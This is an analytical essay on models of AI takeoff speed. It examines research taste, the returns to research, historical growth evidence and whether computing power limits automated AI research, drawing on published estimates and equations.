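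Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose estimating p directly from a capability index instead of using simulation. Apart from the problem of assuming a power law, the estimate depends on where the index has its zero. If an index grows exponentially and now stands at 2, its p is 1. Adding 1 to every value changes p to 1.5, and subtracting 1 changes it to 0.5, though the history is the same. Jafari and colleagues set their index to zero at a reference date, so near that date the measured p would be close to zero however fast AI was improving. Effective compute avoids this problem because it has a natural zero.

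### Research taste

In the AI Futures Model, m comes mainly from research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Total research effort is

R = T × X

where T is the average taste of the company's researchers, human and AI. A median human researcher has a taste of 1. In the December version, someone at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7, so the same experiments teach that person 3.7 times as much. An AI's position on this scale rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which makes its taste a power of effective compute. AIs replace the researchers they surpass, so average taste rises slowly at first and then follows the AIs.

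A survey with 12 responses gives slight support, within the human range, to the assumption that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount. Beyond that range, the assumption is extrapolation. If it held, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 45 times as well as a typical researcher, and nobody knows whether experiments that good exist. To estimate how fast AI taste improves, the project looked at how fast AI has passed through the human range in other skills. This evidence suits the project's question better than it suits Davidson's, because the project is asking about progress within one skill, but choosing experiments may not resemble the skills in the sample.

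Kwa also doubted the averaging, because a few exceptional people can set the direction for a whole lab. The project's team replied that they had meant to try something other than a simple mean but ran out of time. Kwa's own model has no separate term for taste and treats early taste as a continuation of the planning that coding requires.

The project isolates the effect of taste by holding computing power and coding labour fixed after full automation. Each doubling of research speed then takes b times as long as the one before. From the equations above,

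b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With Lifland's December parameters, the median b was 1.2, so each doubling took 20 per cent longer than the last and taste alone did not produce an explosion. In 38 per cent of runs, b was below 1 and each doubling was faster than the last. In 17 per cent, it was below 0.7, at least as aggressive as the central case in *AI 2027*. The model's takeoffs are faster than these figures suggest because computing power keeps growing.

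The median is sensitive to estimates of research taste. In August, after seeing results from a forthcoming test of research taste, Lifland raised the multiplier for top researchers from 3.7 to 4 and the rate at which AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3. These changes raise m by 16 per cent, because m is proportional to that rate and to the logarithm of the multiplier. If β stays the same, b falls from 1.2 to 1.06. Kokotajlo's values of 4 for the multiplier and 3 for the rate would give a b of 0.89. A thousandfold rise in research speed would take 26 times as long as the first doubling with the December values, 13 times with Lifland's new ones and 6 times with Kokotajlo's. The two forecasters use the same equation, but their different guesses for the rate at which AI taste improves are enough to determine whether growth speeds up or slows down.

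Greenblatt's main objection to GATE is that it lacks anything like this. Greenblatt reads its assumptions as "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance", whether in speed or in quality. Greenblatt's own median takeoff was much faster than GATE's 95th-percentile scenario, and changing the parameters did not seem to close the gap, which suggests that the disagreement is about the equations. Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some parts, so some of these objections may apply to the explanation of the model rather than the model itself. The AI Futures Project notes that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to model well what happens after AI research is fully automated.

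### Limits to efficiency

Algorithms cannot improve forever, so a model that runs far enough needs to include a limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that returns to research worsen as software approaches its limits, and the AI Futures Model assumes that research taste levels off. The AI Futures Project finds that the limit in its model usually makes little difference before superintelligence. Greenblatt could not tell how GATE handles the approach to a limit and called it one of the most important questions about takeoff.

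A compact model shows how much the ceiling's shape can matter. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures capability x from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current research methods:

dx/dt = r(1 − x)^β × e^Φ

The first factor, r, is the baseline speed of research. The second falls to zero at the limit, with an assumed β of 2. The third is the boost from AI, which depends on capability half a year earlier. Its strength is the gain a multiplied by χ, the share of the gain that survives testing, review and the training of a successor. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle when

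χa(1 − x)/β > 1

Burtsev places human-level AI at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, and sets r so that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys. Going from human-level AI to superintelligence then takes 72 years without feedback, 53 years with a gain of 0.5, 12 years with a gain of 3, and about five months with a gain of 15. Nobody has directly measured the gain, β or how quickly χ rises, and Burtsev chose their values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour. The half-year delay is only a plausible figure.

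Even the 72-year wait for superintelligence without feedback comes from the assumed ceiling. With β = 1 instead of 2, and r adjusted to keep human-level AI in 2050, the wait falls to 32 years. Burtsev also concludes that more computing power or staff speeds up progress without making it self-amplifying. This conclusion follows from including both in r, outside the feedback term. In the AI Futures Model, more training compute directly improves the AI's research taste, so it is harder to separate speeding up progress from making it self-amplifying.

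### Delays

A better algorithm helps little until someone trains a model with it. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* pointed out that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if delays like this shrink towards zero. Davidson had treated the time needed to reorganise work as a reason to assume a smaller gap between partial and full automation. The reviewer accepted that this shifts the length of takeoff in the right direction but doubted that it gives the right path.

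The power law from earlier illustrates the objection. With p = 1.5, A becomes infinite at t = 2. If the speed of progress instead depends on what A was half a time unit earlier, and A was 1 until the start, then A is only 5.7 at t = 2. It still eventually outgrows every exponential, but it is finite at every date because past capability is always finite. A delay therefore changes the kind of curve, while a smaller gap does not.

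Burtsev's equations imply a related speed limit. If each improvement produces two of the same size in the next cycle, and a cycle takes six months, the effect can at most double every six months, however much research effort a company adds.

The AI Futures Model ignored retraining until August 2026, when the project began to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, suspected that other steps were still missing. Halstead's personal forecast therefore gives a 25 per cent chance that an unknown bottleneck makes takeoff last at least six months. This allowance for structural uncertainty is sensible, but the 25 per cent is another guess.

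### Testing one link at a time

Davidson's reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, and looking for surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. Both tests would be useful, but a failed forecast from the whole model doesn't show which part of it is wrong. METR's October 2026 estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress was well above the values that were likely under the AI Futures Model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then considered changes to both the parameters and the equations, but could not firmly conclude which were wrong.

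Testing each equation separately would make such failures easier to trace. For the automation curve, for instance, METR suggests repeating uplift studies over time and giving older models the work people now do with newer ones.

| Equation | Source of its shape | Source of its numbers | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of computing power and staff | Convenience | Fitted to recent trends, then expert guess | Later figures for chips and hiring |
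| Effective compute, E = C × S | Convenience | Fitted to past efficiency gains | Comparing old and new algorithms at several scales |
| Share of tasks automated | Convenience | Expert guess, partly based on uplift surveys and trials | Repeated uplift trials with successive AI models |
| Combining tasks into labour | Borrowed from economics | Expert guess | Comparing the speed of whole projects with the share of tasks automated |
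| Combining labour and experiments | Borrowed from economics | Expert guess | Cases where a laboratory gained computing power but not staff, or the reverse |
| Research taste | Expert guess | Small survey and progress in other skills | Asking people and AIs to choose between experiments with known but hidden results |
| Diminishing returns to research | Borrowed from economics | Expert guess informed by past progress | Long records of research effort and efficiency |
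| Ceiling on efficiency or taste | Convenience | Expert guess | Signs that returns worsen as one family of methods matures |
| Retraining delay | Knowledge of how companies train AI | Expert guess | Records of the time from a discovery to a trained successor |

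## Do historical records show progress feeding on itself?

Most equations in takeoff models have hardly any record to test them against. The research equation is an exception, because economists have used it for decades outside AI. They have fitted versions of it to thousands of years of world output and to data from single industries, and researchers have recently applied it to AI software. In its general form,

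growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of a technology (such as the efficiency of algorithms), I is research effort, and θ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment, and is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. As before, β measures how much harder progress becomes.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to estimate these exponents. Much depends on their ratio, r = λ/β, known as the returns to research. Under steady growth, r needs only two measurements. If A grows by the same percentage every year, the right-hand side of the equation must stay constant, so I^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. This gives

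r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of I)

If effort grows by 4 per cent a year and the technology by 2 per cent, r is 0.5. For each doubling of A to take the same time as the one before, effort must then be 2^(1/r) = 4 times as large.

Progress feeds on itself when A also raises I. Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research, and doubling their software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many of them on the same chips. Effort then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). The growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

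Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first there is one researcher, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. If every later doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months, 4.5 months and so on. If every later doubling needs one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so showing that they get harder does not rule out an explosion.

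### Twelve thousand years of world output

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer used population as the measure of research effort. More people have more ideas, and before modern times better technology mostly fed more people instead of making them richer. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea and ideas do not get harder to find, population grows at a percentage rate proportional to its own size. This is the power law dA/dt = A^p with p = 2, and it produces the hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues had fitted in 1960. Kremer found that the population growth rate did rise roughly in line with population for most of history.

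Kremer also tested the theory without fitting a curve to a time series. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another. If the theory is right, the regions with the most people should have developed technology fastest and become the most crowded. By about 1500 there were nearly five people per square kilometre in Europe, Asia and Africa together, about 0.4 in the Americas and less than 0.03 in Australia. The order matches the prediction, but there are only a handful of regions, and they differed in soil, climate and domesticable animals.

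The proportional rule failed in the late 1960s. World population was then about 3.6 billion and growing by roughly 2 per cent a year. It has since more than doubled, so the rule would put growth near 5 per cent, but the real figure is below 1 per cent. Kremer's fuller model allows for this, because people who become rich enough have fewer children. New ideas stopped leading to more research effort through population growth, though more effort may still lead to more ideas. This matters for AI because a company could use better software to run more AI researchers, much as more food once led to more people.

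Other curves also fit the long record. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted world output with three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled about every quarter of a million years in the first period and every 900 years in the second, and it now doubles about every 15 years. A hyperbola implies that the growth rate rises continuously, whereas in Hanson's model it stays constant for long periods and then jumps. The next jump could shorten the doubling time to days or weeks, but the record contains only two jumps, far too few to estimate when a third might come.

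David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) added chance to the equation. Random shocks push output up or down at every step, so the fitted model assigns a probability to each observation instead of drawing one smooth curve. Roodman fitted it to world output since 10,000 BC and found that the growth rate rises in proportion to output raised to the power 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. Most observations were close to the middle of the model's predictions. The median date at which output becomes infinite was 2047, which Roodman treated as a sign that the pattern cannot continue indefinitely, not as a literal forecast.

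The past half-century fits this model badly. World output is nearly five times what it was in 1970, so the growth rate should have more than doubled. Instead it has fallen from about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent. Shocks can explain a few slow years, but fifty years of slower growth suggests that the equation has changed.

The early figures are also partly reconstructed from assumptions, since nobody counted the world's population or output in 5000 BC. Bradford DeLong's widely used output series, for example, estimates early incomes from population growth, using a relation like the one in Kremer's theory, so a model of that kind will naturally fit the data. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) argues that the figures for most of the period are too unreliable to show steadily rising growth, and that much of the apparent support for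 it comes from the industrial revolution. This seems right. Growth is clearly much faster now than it was in the Stone Age, but the data do not show whether it rose along a hyperbola or in a few jumps.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, the critic of World2, built a growth model in which improving computers eventually make the whole economy accelerate. He then looked for signs of that acceleration in better data. The model's behavior depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs.

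Hanson describes a typical simulation in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*. The number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10 per cent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and workers is 1.25. The rate of innovation never changes, but economic growth speeds up because capital earns a growing share of income, so the same 10 per cent improvement adds more to growth each year.

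Whether growth accelerates depends strongly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Each 1 per cent rise in effective capital per worker changes the ratio of capital's income to labour's by (σ − 1)/σ per cent. If σ is 1.25, improvements that raise effective capital per worker by 10 per cent a year raise the ratio by 2 per cent a year. Capital's share of income then goes from a third to half in about 35 years, or sooner if people also build more machines. If σ is 0.8, the same improvements lower the ratio by 2.5 per cent a year, so workers become the bottleneck and growth does not accelerate.

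Nordhaus drew six predictions from the model, and the best estimates had the wrong sign for four of them. For example, productivity growth should have been rising but was slowing. The share of income going to capital should approach 100 per cent but was far below that. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, takes this to mean not before 2100.

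The tests are good evidence that the whole economy had not started to accelerate when Nordhaus ran them. They are much weaker evidence about AI research, which is a tiny part of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could speed up its own development, and other tasks whose results are easy to check, well before it speeds up economic output. National statistics would then be among the last to show the speedup. An income share that takes decades to move is also a poor early warning of something that could happen in a year or two.

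### Falling research productivity

Records for single industries are shorter but far more reliable, and they measure research effort directly. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared growth in several fields with the number of researchers working in each. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s, while productivity growth did not rise. Productivity growth per researcher fell by a factor of about 41.

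The steady-growth ratio, r, gives very different returns in the two cases, though people often cite these figures as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year and research effort by about 7 per cent, so r was about 5. Each doubling needed only 15 per cent more effort than the last, which compounds to the 18-fold increase over some twenty doublings. For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate implies an r of 0.32, so each doubling of productivity needs nearly nine times as much effort as the last. If better chips had automatically produced more chip designers, progress in chips would have exploded, while the same loop in the wider economy would have produced growth that slowed toward zero.

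The estimate for the whole economy also has a more basic weakness, which is that the data contain little information about λ and β separately. When Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate each one from the same data, they found that research effort and productivity had both risen so steadily from 1948 to 2014 that their correlation was 0.974. As a rule of thumb, this shrinks the information about the separate exponents to 1 − 0.974², or about 5%, of what it would otherwise be, so 66 yearly observations are worth about three. The best fit had a λ of 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and a β of 5.42 (standard error 2.51), but a λ of zero could not be statistically ruled out (p = 0.13). If λ were zero, the number of researchers would have had no effect on productivity growth, and automating research would not speed it up.

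Erdil and colleagues argue that these data give no reason to believe that research affects productivity, though almost everyone believes it does. They suspect that part of the problem is how research effort is measured. Bloom and colleagues also had trouble measuring effort, and dropped some cases because of it. The price of light, for example, fell partly because of research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they saw no way to add up all the relevant work.

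Earlier estimates disagree about whether discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. In the table of estimates in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), the exponent on research effort ranges from 0.1 to 0.85, and the exponent on existing ideas, which corresponds to 1 − β, ranges from 0.02 to 1.44. Values above 1 for the second exponent would mean that discoveries make the next ones easier to find, so technology would accelerate even with a constant number of researchers. The studies measure different things in different countries, which probably accounts for part of the spread.

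### Chess programs and other software

The best data on software come from Stockfish, a free chess program that its developers constantly update. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency, based on how much less computing a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's main testing platform.

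Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and effort by 23 per cent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. A full statistical fit of the research equation to the same data gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The two results are on opposite sides of the threshold because the simple ratio is valid only under steady growth. With an r of 0.83, effort growing by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent in the long run. If the fitted equation is right, the fast progress of these years was temporary, and the simple ratio overstates r.

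Effort did seem to matter this time. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to the first 80 per cent of the record, it predicted the rest slightly better than a version in which effort had no effect. They chose the split so that the first part included a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. They also could not rule out that people ran more tests because progress looked promising, in which case progress would partly have driven effort.

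For four other fields they had only one long-run figure for efficiency growth, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject:

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (SAT) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
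| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

One figure cannot determine several parameters, so the researchers started from broad assumptions about the exponents, with r equally likely to be above or below 1, and updated them using that figure. The resulting ranges are valid only if the equation is right, which a single figure cannot test. Only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1, and its two-year doubling time was inferred from a remark in another paper that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for chips.

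Takeoff models still rely on these numbers. *GATE* (2025) takes returns of about 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues, then divides an assumed λ of 0.4 by 1.25 to get 0.32 for the exponent that makes progress harder. But it uses a λ of 0.14 to set the overall speed of research. With an exponent of 0.32, that λ would imply returns of 0.44, which is below the threshold of 1.

### The same ratio for language models

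Language models matter most for takeoff, and their record is short. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast training algorithms have improved, measured by how much less computing power a given level of capability needs each year. The estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year. Taking 2.5-fold for the growth of effort, the middle estimate of efficiency growth gives

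r = ln 3 / ln 2.5 = 1.10 / 0.92 = 1.2

| Efficiency growth per year | What the estimate covers | r | Effort needed for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main training phase, small models | 0.4 | 4.8 times |
| 3-fold | Main training phase | 1.2 | 1.8 times |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.5 | 1.3 times |

Taken at face value, the first row implies that progress from automated research would slow down, and the last row implies that it would accelerate. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, including progress that may help only large models. They also depend on how research effort is counted. If efficiency triples each year, r is 1.6 when staff doubles each year and exactly 1 when staff triples.

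Eth and Davidson also reach a wide range. They start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which they note omits both new abilities that efficiency figures miss and improvements made after the main training phase. Counting either might as much as double r. They add a rough estimate for algorithms in general, whose efficiency improved by a median of 28 per cent a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent. That makes r about 4, though they advise taking it with "an especially large grain of salt". Their best guess is between 1 and 4, which they reduce to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose supply of chips is fixed.

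Forethought's follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turns the same reasoning into a single number:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training phase | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
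| No new, larger scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before research is automated | 1.2 |

The first row comes from data, but most of the others are largely judgement. For instance, the factor of two in the second row, which allows for greater capability, is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. The final result is 1.02 with 1.7, 1.5 with 2.5, and 0.6 with no allowance for greater capability.

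Davidson and Houlden assume that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. They report a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would accelerate after research is automated. But their assumption already places 58 per cent of the probability above 1, so the 60 per cent figure comes from the assumed range and is not additional evidence. They acknowledge how much guesswork the model contains and call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

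### A product of three elasticities

So far the threshold of r = 1 has assumed that AI does all the research and that better software translates one for one into more research effort. Neither is true today. In their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that needs neither assumption. AI progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

(return to research) × (elasticity of research effort to AI capabilities) × (elasticity of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

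The first factor is r. The second is how much AI capability rises as algorithms improve, and the third is how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable. In the fully automated company, the second and third factors multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to the earlier one on r alone.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For r they use 1, because algorithms, staff and computing power for experiments all seem to have grown about threefold a year. For the third factor they use 6.5, the number of index points that AI gains when effective compute rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The loop is then strong enough if each extra point raises research effort by at least

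1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.15, or 15 per cent

One point separates two neighbouring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff put their productivity uplift at fourfold in a survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain.

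They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. The survey figure makes this more convincing because they think fourfold is very likely too high. Speeding up engineers' tasks also speeds up research as a whole by less. A twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent per point.

The threshold is much less certain. With the three values of r in the table for language models, it would be 35, 13 or 6 per cent. The estimated 9 per cent is above the 6 per cent threshold, so choosing a different published figure for efficiency growth is enough to reverse the conclusion. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year. If AI had given no help during the first eight points and produced the whole fourfold gain during the last eight, the recent rate would be 17 per cent, above the central threshold of 13 per cent.

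The calculation also rests on several assumptions about how research works:

- Efficiency and effort were growing steadily, so the simple ratio gives r. This is the assumption that failed for Stockfish.
- People, AI systems and experiments all add to one total of research effort, and a given amount of effort from AI runs into diminishing returns just as human effort does.
- Better algorithms raise capability exactly as much as an equal increase in computing power.
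- AI systems themselves made up a small part of research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months, so this may no longer hold.
- Higher revenue does not buy more computing power. In reality it does, so this assumption makes acceleration look less likely than it is.

There is some evidence against treating AI and human effort alike. When METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, they found improvements quickly but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Returns to human work on the same problem fell much more slowly. An r estimated from human researchers may therefore be too high for AI researchers, at least for the systems METR tested.

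Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the middle factor, using company accounts. If companies spend their money efficiently, the effect of more capable AI on research effort equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by γ, the value of extra capability compared with extra copies. Older studies put γ between 0.15 and 0.3 per index point. At the higher value, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15 per cent threshold. At the lower value, even spending the whole budget would fall just short. No company has published its share, and outsiders could learn a good deal if one did.

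The paper also calls for laboratories to publish other data, including the computing power used to train models since 2024, the number of researchers by role and seniority, and research spending over time, with a price index to adjust for changing prices. For the middle factor, it proposes randomised trials of how much productivity researchers gain from a more capable model. It also suggests asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. METR's later study of Anthropic gives outsiders a more direct estimate of how much AI is speeding up research.

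### When the exponent changes

These estimates describe an exponent over some past range, and a takeoff would quickly leave that range. Eth and Davidson defend a constant exponent by pointing to solar panels and transistors, whose costs fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, sometimes over many orders of magnitude. American growth also stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially, as the research equation allows. These are good reasons to start with a constant exponent, but research effort in those cases grew over decades, and an AI company might multiply its effort a thousandfold in months. Eth and Davidson say the form of the equation is one of the likelier places for a mistake that would overturn their analysis.

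Cunningham and colleagues show how even an accurately measured exponent can mislead. Suppose that training an AI involves two processes whose computing costs add up, and that AI can improve only one of them. If each accounts for half the cost, making the process it can improve ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45 per cent, while making it infinitely efficient cuts the total by only 50 per cent. A researcher who measured the first few improvements would see large returns and could not tell from the total alone that they were about to run out. Similarly, an algorithm that has already reached half its maximum possible efficiency can improve only by a factor of two.

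Davidson and Houlden allow for this by letting r fall by a constant amount with each doubling of software, until it reaches zero at a ceiling. They put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can automate all AI research. With their median values, r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, so r drops below 1 after a sixth of that distance, when software has become roughly 70 times better. Progress slows from then on. If r stayed at 1.2 until software neared the ceiling, progress would keep accelerating over nearly all of the 11 orders of magnitude. Present data cannot distinguish these two paths, because they start from the same value and separate only after research has been automated.

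## Does the evidence show whether computing power limits automated research?

AI could multiply a laboratory's research labour within months, while its supply of chips would grow much more slowly. Davidson and Houlden allowed for this by cutting their estimate of the returns to research from 4 to 3. That is a small cut, and it may be too small if extra thinking is a poor substitute for extra experiments.

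### A hundred times the labour

Takeoff models usually combine the two inputs with a CES function, like those in the AI Futures Model. Let L be research labour, human and AI, and K the computing power for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. With equal weights, research effort is

F = (0.5 L^q + 0.5 K^q)^(1/q)

The parameter q sets the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − q). Economists call the inputs complements when this elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When the elasticity is exactly 1, q is zero and the function becomes the square root of L × K.

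Suppose AI raises labour 100-fold and the laboratory gets no more chips. If the elasticity is 0.5, q is −1 and effort rises to 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 2. If the elasticity is 1, effort rises to the square root of 100, which is 10. If the elasticity is 2, q is 0.5 and effort rises to (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or about 30.

The record of a growing industry would hardly distinguish these cases. Suppose that labour has grown 2.5-fold a year and computing power threefold a year, for five years:

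| Elasticity | Effort after five years of growth in both | Effort if only labour rises, 100-fold | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 139 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 154 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 162 | 30 | no limit |

The five-year results correspond to growth of 2.68-fold a year at the lowest elasticity and 2.77-fold a year at the highest. Published estimates of algorithmic progress are far too imprecise to distinguish between these two rates.

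Software progress could speed up greatly even if labour and compute are complements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a q of −0.2 (an elasticity of 0.83) and finds that unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. With equal weights on labour and compute, the maximum speed-up for a negative q is 2^(−1/q), which is 32 here. It is about 6 for an elasticity of 0.71 and about 100 for 0.87. An estimate would therefore have to be very precise to distinguish a modest speed-up from an enormous one. The article quotes Epoch AI as knowing of no good estimate.

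### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply one by looking at prices. If a laboratory keeps its costs down, the mix of inputs it buys should follow

ln(K/L) = elasticity × ln(w/c) + constant

where w is the wage and c is the price of a unit of computation. Suppose computation becomes half as expensive relative to wages. A laboratory with an elasticity of 0.5 buys 1.4 times as much computation per researcher, so computing takes a smaller part of its budget. With an elasticity of 2 it buys four times as much, and computing takes a larger part.

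Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024, which gives fewer than 30 yearly observations. Headcounts come from a business database and computing prices from cloud rental rates. The best wage figures come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's published financial statements, and Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. They assume that AI did none of the research in these years.

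When computing power was measured directly, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power was 2.58. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for doubtful data. This estimate would make the two strong substitutes. If they had equal weights, 100 times the labour with the same computing power would raise research effort about 35-fold.

Whitfill and Wu then redefined K as the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research computing divided by the computing it uses to train its models. They did this because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about leading models as those models grow. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. The elasticity can't be negative in theory, but zero is within one standard error of the estimate. At zero, extra researchers add nothing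 unless the number of experiments also rises.

The estimate reverses depending on whether the price is for a unit of computation or for a near-frontier experiment. Laboratories bought far more computation per employee as its unit price fell, as they would if it could replace labour. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive, because the computation each one needed grew faster than the unit price fell. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on these experiments even as the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, which suggests that they could not do without them.

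Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Variation | Elasticity, computing power | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

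The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this overstates the similarity in the first column. Changing the method for computing prices moves the elasticity from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which is just below 1 and implies complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't rule out complements either.

The more serious problem is that they had no record of research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would not change, but if it varied, both could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent.

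This assumption weakens the near-frontier estimate most, because a constant ratio means that the number of experiments never changes. Training computing then appears on both sides of the equation being fitted, and the measure of experiments drops out. The equation now tests only whether headcount followed relative prices, with training computing held fixed. Headcount hardly followed them, but that is little evidence about whether researchers can manage with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

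In Whitfill and Wu's model, AI can fully replace human researchers and the supply of chips is fixed. Whether growth becomes explosive then depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. If the elasticity is above 1, growth becomes explosive when the returns to research exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, the returns multiplied by labour's share of research effort, perhaps a third, must exceed 1. If it is below 1, growth becomes explosive only if each discovery makes the next one easier, and in that case even a fixed human staff would eventually produce explosive growth. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

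### Would automated researchers need as many experiments?

Extra labour can save computing power. Whitfill and Wu give the examples of designing experiments more carefully, choosing better ones and trying ideas at small scale first. Human researchers have had limited reason to develop such methods, because their supply of chips has kept growing. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and no new chips would have much more reason to develop them. Past purchases can't show how effective methods would be if nobody had yet needed to invent them.

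Estimates from yearly data may also understate how far a laboratory could adapt. A company can't redesign its research in the same year that prices change, and economists generally expect substitution to be easier over longer periods. This is a fair reason to distrust a very low estimate of the elasticity of substitution. The objection is weaker for a takeoff that lasts months, because the short-run elasticity then applies, unless AI researchers also reorganise their work much faster than people do.

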